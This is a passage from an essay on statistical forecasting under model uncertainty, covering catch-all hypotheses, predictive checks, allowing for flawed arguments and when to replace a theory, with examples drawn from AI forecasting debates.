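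Confidence can also shift back and forth forever between two theories that are equally far from the truth, and the theory closest to the truth overall may still predict poorly the particular thing someone wants to know. Similarly, the 2023 scoring of Hanson and Yudkowsky could show at most which of them had been less surprised, since neither had expected today's language models.

The researcher could add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", but she would have to assign a probability to each outcome under it, and nobody knows what unimagined theories would predict. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 5% and divides the rest equally between A and B. If she assumes that every number of passes from 0 to 20 is equally likely under the catch-all, observing 16 passes raises its probability to about 95%. If she instead assumes that exactly 16 passes had a 1 in 10,000 chance under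 it, its probability falls to just under 4%. Gelman and Shalizi therefore warn that adding a catch-all is more than a small technical correction.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another theory at least as well, but nobody had thought of it yet. His examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He calls these missing theories unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's scientists probably overlook some too. Critics can reply that far more scientists are now looking, with better methods, but this is less reassuring about intelligence, where there is no agreed theory and the machines keep changing.

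Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, makes a similar point about AI in *Memo on the grain of truth problem* (2024). He lists well-known frameworks that missed something important. For instance, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which copies of particular human minds come first. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future with many specialised systems, but language models turned out to be generalists. Sempere suggests watching events closely for new hypotheses and preparing to act quickly when surprised, though he thinks both take considerable resources.

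### Predictive checks

Statisticians can often discover that a model is wrong before they have a better one. Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks, which work as follows:

1. Fit the model to the data, which gives a probability for each possible value of its unknown quantities.
2. Draw a set of values at random according to those probabilities.
3. Use them to simulate a new dataset of the same size and kind as the real one.
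4. Repeat this many times.
5. Choose a feature of the data that would reveal an error worth knowing about, such as the number of tests passed.
6. Compare this feature in the real data with its range in the simulations.

If the real data look unlike almost all the simulations, something in the model is wrong. In the example, theory B has no unknown quantities, so the researcher can skip the first two steps and repeatedly simulate 20 tests, each with a 40% chance of success. Only about 3 simulations in 10,000 will reach 16 passes. She learns that B is probably wrong, even if she doesn't know what should replace it.

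Gelman and Shalizi want to learn how a model fails, since with enough data almost any model will fail somewhere. In one study, Gelman and Gary King measured how redrawing electoral districts affected bias towards one party in US state legislatures. Their first model assumed that redrawing shifted the bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect depend on how biased the state had been before. The new model showed that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party had benefited from it. The first model could not have shown this, however carefully they had estimated its parameters.

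The AI Futures Project could apply the same method to its November 2026 forecast by checking whether the simulated futures it kept also resemble what has happened to revenue and time horizons.

Passing a check means little unless the check was severe in Mayo's sense, meaning that it would probably have found a flaw if there were one. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman regards his own approach as essentially error-statistical, although he uses Bayesian models.

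A stricter Bayesian would object that an improbable result is no reason to reject a theory unless another theory makes it more probable. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable, even with a fair coin. Gelman and Shalizi can reply that a check concerns a chosen feature, such as the number of heads, and that scientists often know something is wrong with a theory before they have a replacement. But the objection does show that a failed check, though a good reason to look for a new theory, doesn't determine how much confidence to withdraw from the old one.

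### The chance that the argument is flawed

A forecaster can also allow for errors she has not thought of by lowering her confidence in advance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event (not the auxiliary assumption of the earlier example) and A means that the argument is sound, then:

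P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

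Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can be sound into three: the background theory is adequate (T), the specific model is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C, which here does not mean the core theory). They treat errors of calculation as independent of the other two, so:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M if T) × P(C)

For a forecast about AI, T corresponds roughly to the core theory, and M to the auxiliary assumptions and inputs. Calculation errors need their own term because they are common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. The wrongly drawn curve that accompanied *AI 2027* was also a calculation error.

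Suppose a forecaster's argument gives an event a 99% chance. She puts the three probabilities at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98, which makes the argument about 84% likely to be sound, and she would give the event a 50% chance if the argument is flawed. Her forecast should then be 91%. If the argument had given 70%, the same correction would have lowered her forecast only to 67%. If the event given 99% doesn't happen, the chance that her argument was flawed rises from 16% to 91%.

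The same correction applies to Shah's example. Suppose Yudkowsky's argument for a 99.99% chance of catastrophe has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 92%, which is still very high, but the share of futures in which preventing a pandemic matters has grown from 0.01% to 8%, about an 800-fold increase.

No argument is certain to be sound, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument helps. If each has a 16% chance of being flawed, there is less than a 3% chance that both are. Independent arguments are hard to find, however, and the AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods were not independent.

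### Repair or replacement

No formula determines when a researcher should stop repairing a theory and look for another. If an outcome was unlikely on her theory but likely on a rival theory, she has reason to move towards the rival. She has more reason to look for a new theory if the outcome was unlikely on every theory anyone was defending, as in the example, where theory B gave the outcome a probability of 1 in 3,000.

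It is also a bad sign when several forecasts fail and the core theory is the only assumption they share. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.7 for C and three of her forecasts fail. Each relied on C and on a separate auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.8, and r is 0.25 each time. If the failures are otherwise independent, C falls to 0.54, then 0.37, then 0.23. But if all three forecasts relied on the same auxiliary assumption, one mistake could explain every failure, and C ends up between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on how strongly the rivals' successes are correlated.

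She should also look for a pattern in the errors that remain after she corrects the inputs. Gelman and Shalizi note that statistical models typically treat their errors as random noise, so errors that are mostly in one direction are a sign that the model is missing something. Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low, though a better choice of past cases may be enough to correct them.

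Sometimes new systems don't fit the theory's own categories. For example, Marcus and his critics can both count a language model that writes programs as support for their view. If more and more systems are like this, the distinction between neural networks and symbolic systems may itself need replacing.

Someone who prefers to repair the theory can reply that there is nothing to replace it with. By 1900 physicists had found so many problems with Newtonian physics, including Mercury's orbit, that something clearly had to change, but they had no better theory. Physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics cannot both be entirely right, yet they rely on both. Ord and colleagues likewise require only that a theory be adequate for its purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for calculating an asteroid's path but not for describing the electrons in an atom.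 Similarly, a theory of intelligence may fail for language models and remain a good account of hand-written programs. But its defender has to specify where it still applies before the next result comes in, because otherwise she can exclude each failure as it happens.

She can also argue that it is too soon to judge. In 2024 Sempere criticized Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on the grounds that AI was still much more of a tool than an agent pursuing goals. AI systems now work for hours on software tasks without help, so that criticism already looks weaker. It would have been a mistake to discard the book's whole framework on that basis.

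A new theory also gains little support from fitting the surprise that prompted it, so it has to predict something else that the repaired theory makes unlikely. In the meantime, researchers may not have to choose between the two. When two models each seem partly right, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that contains both as special cases. Researchers could combine Hanson's emphasis on content with Yudkowsky's on architecture in this way, then use data to estimate how much each contributes.

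*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of expert political forecasts, proposes that rival schools stake their reputations on bets agreed in advance, and keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage each other to honour the bets. Rival theorists of intelligence could add a column for outcomes that both sides had given, say, a 5% chance or less. If they make 40 independent forecasts and both sides are well calibrated, that column should contain about two entries at most. Ten entries would suggest that both sides need a new theory, whichever is ahead.
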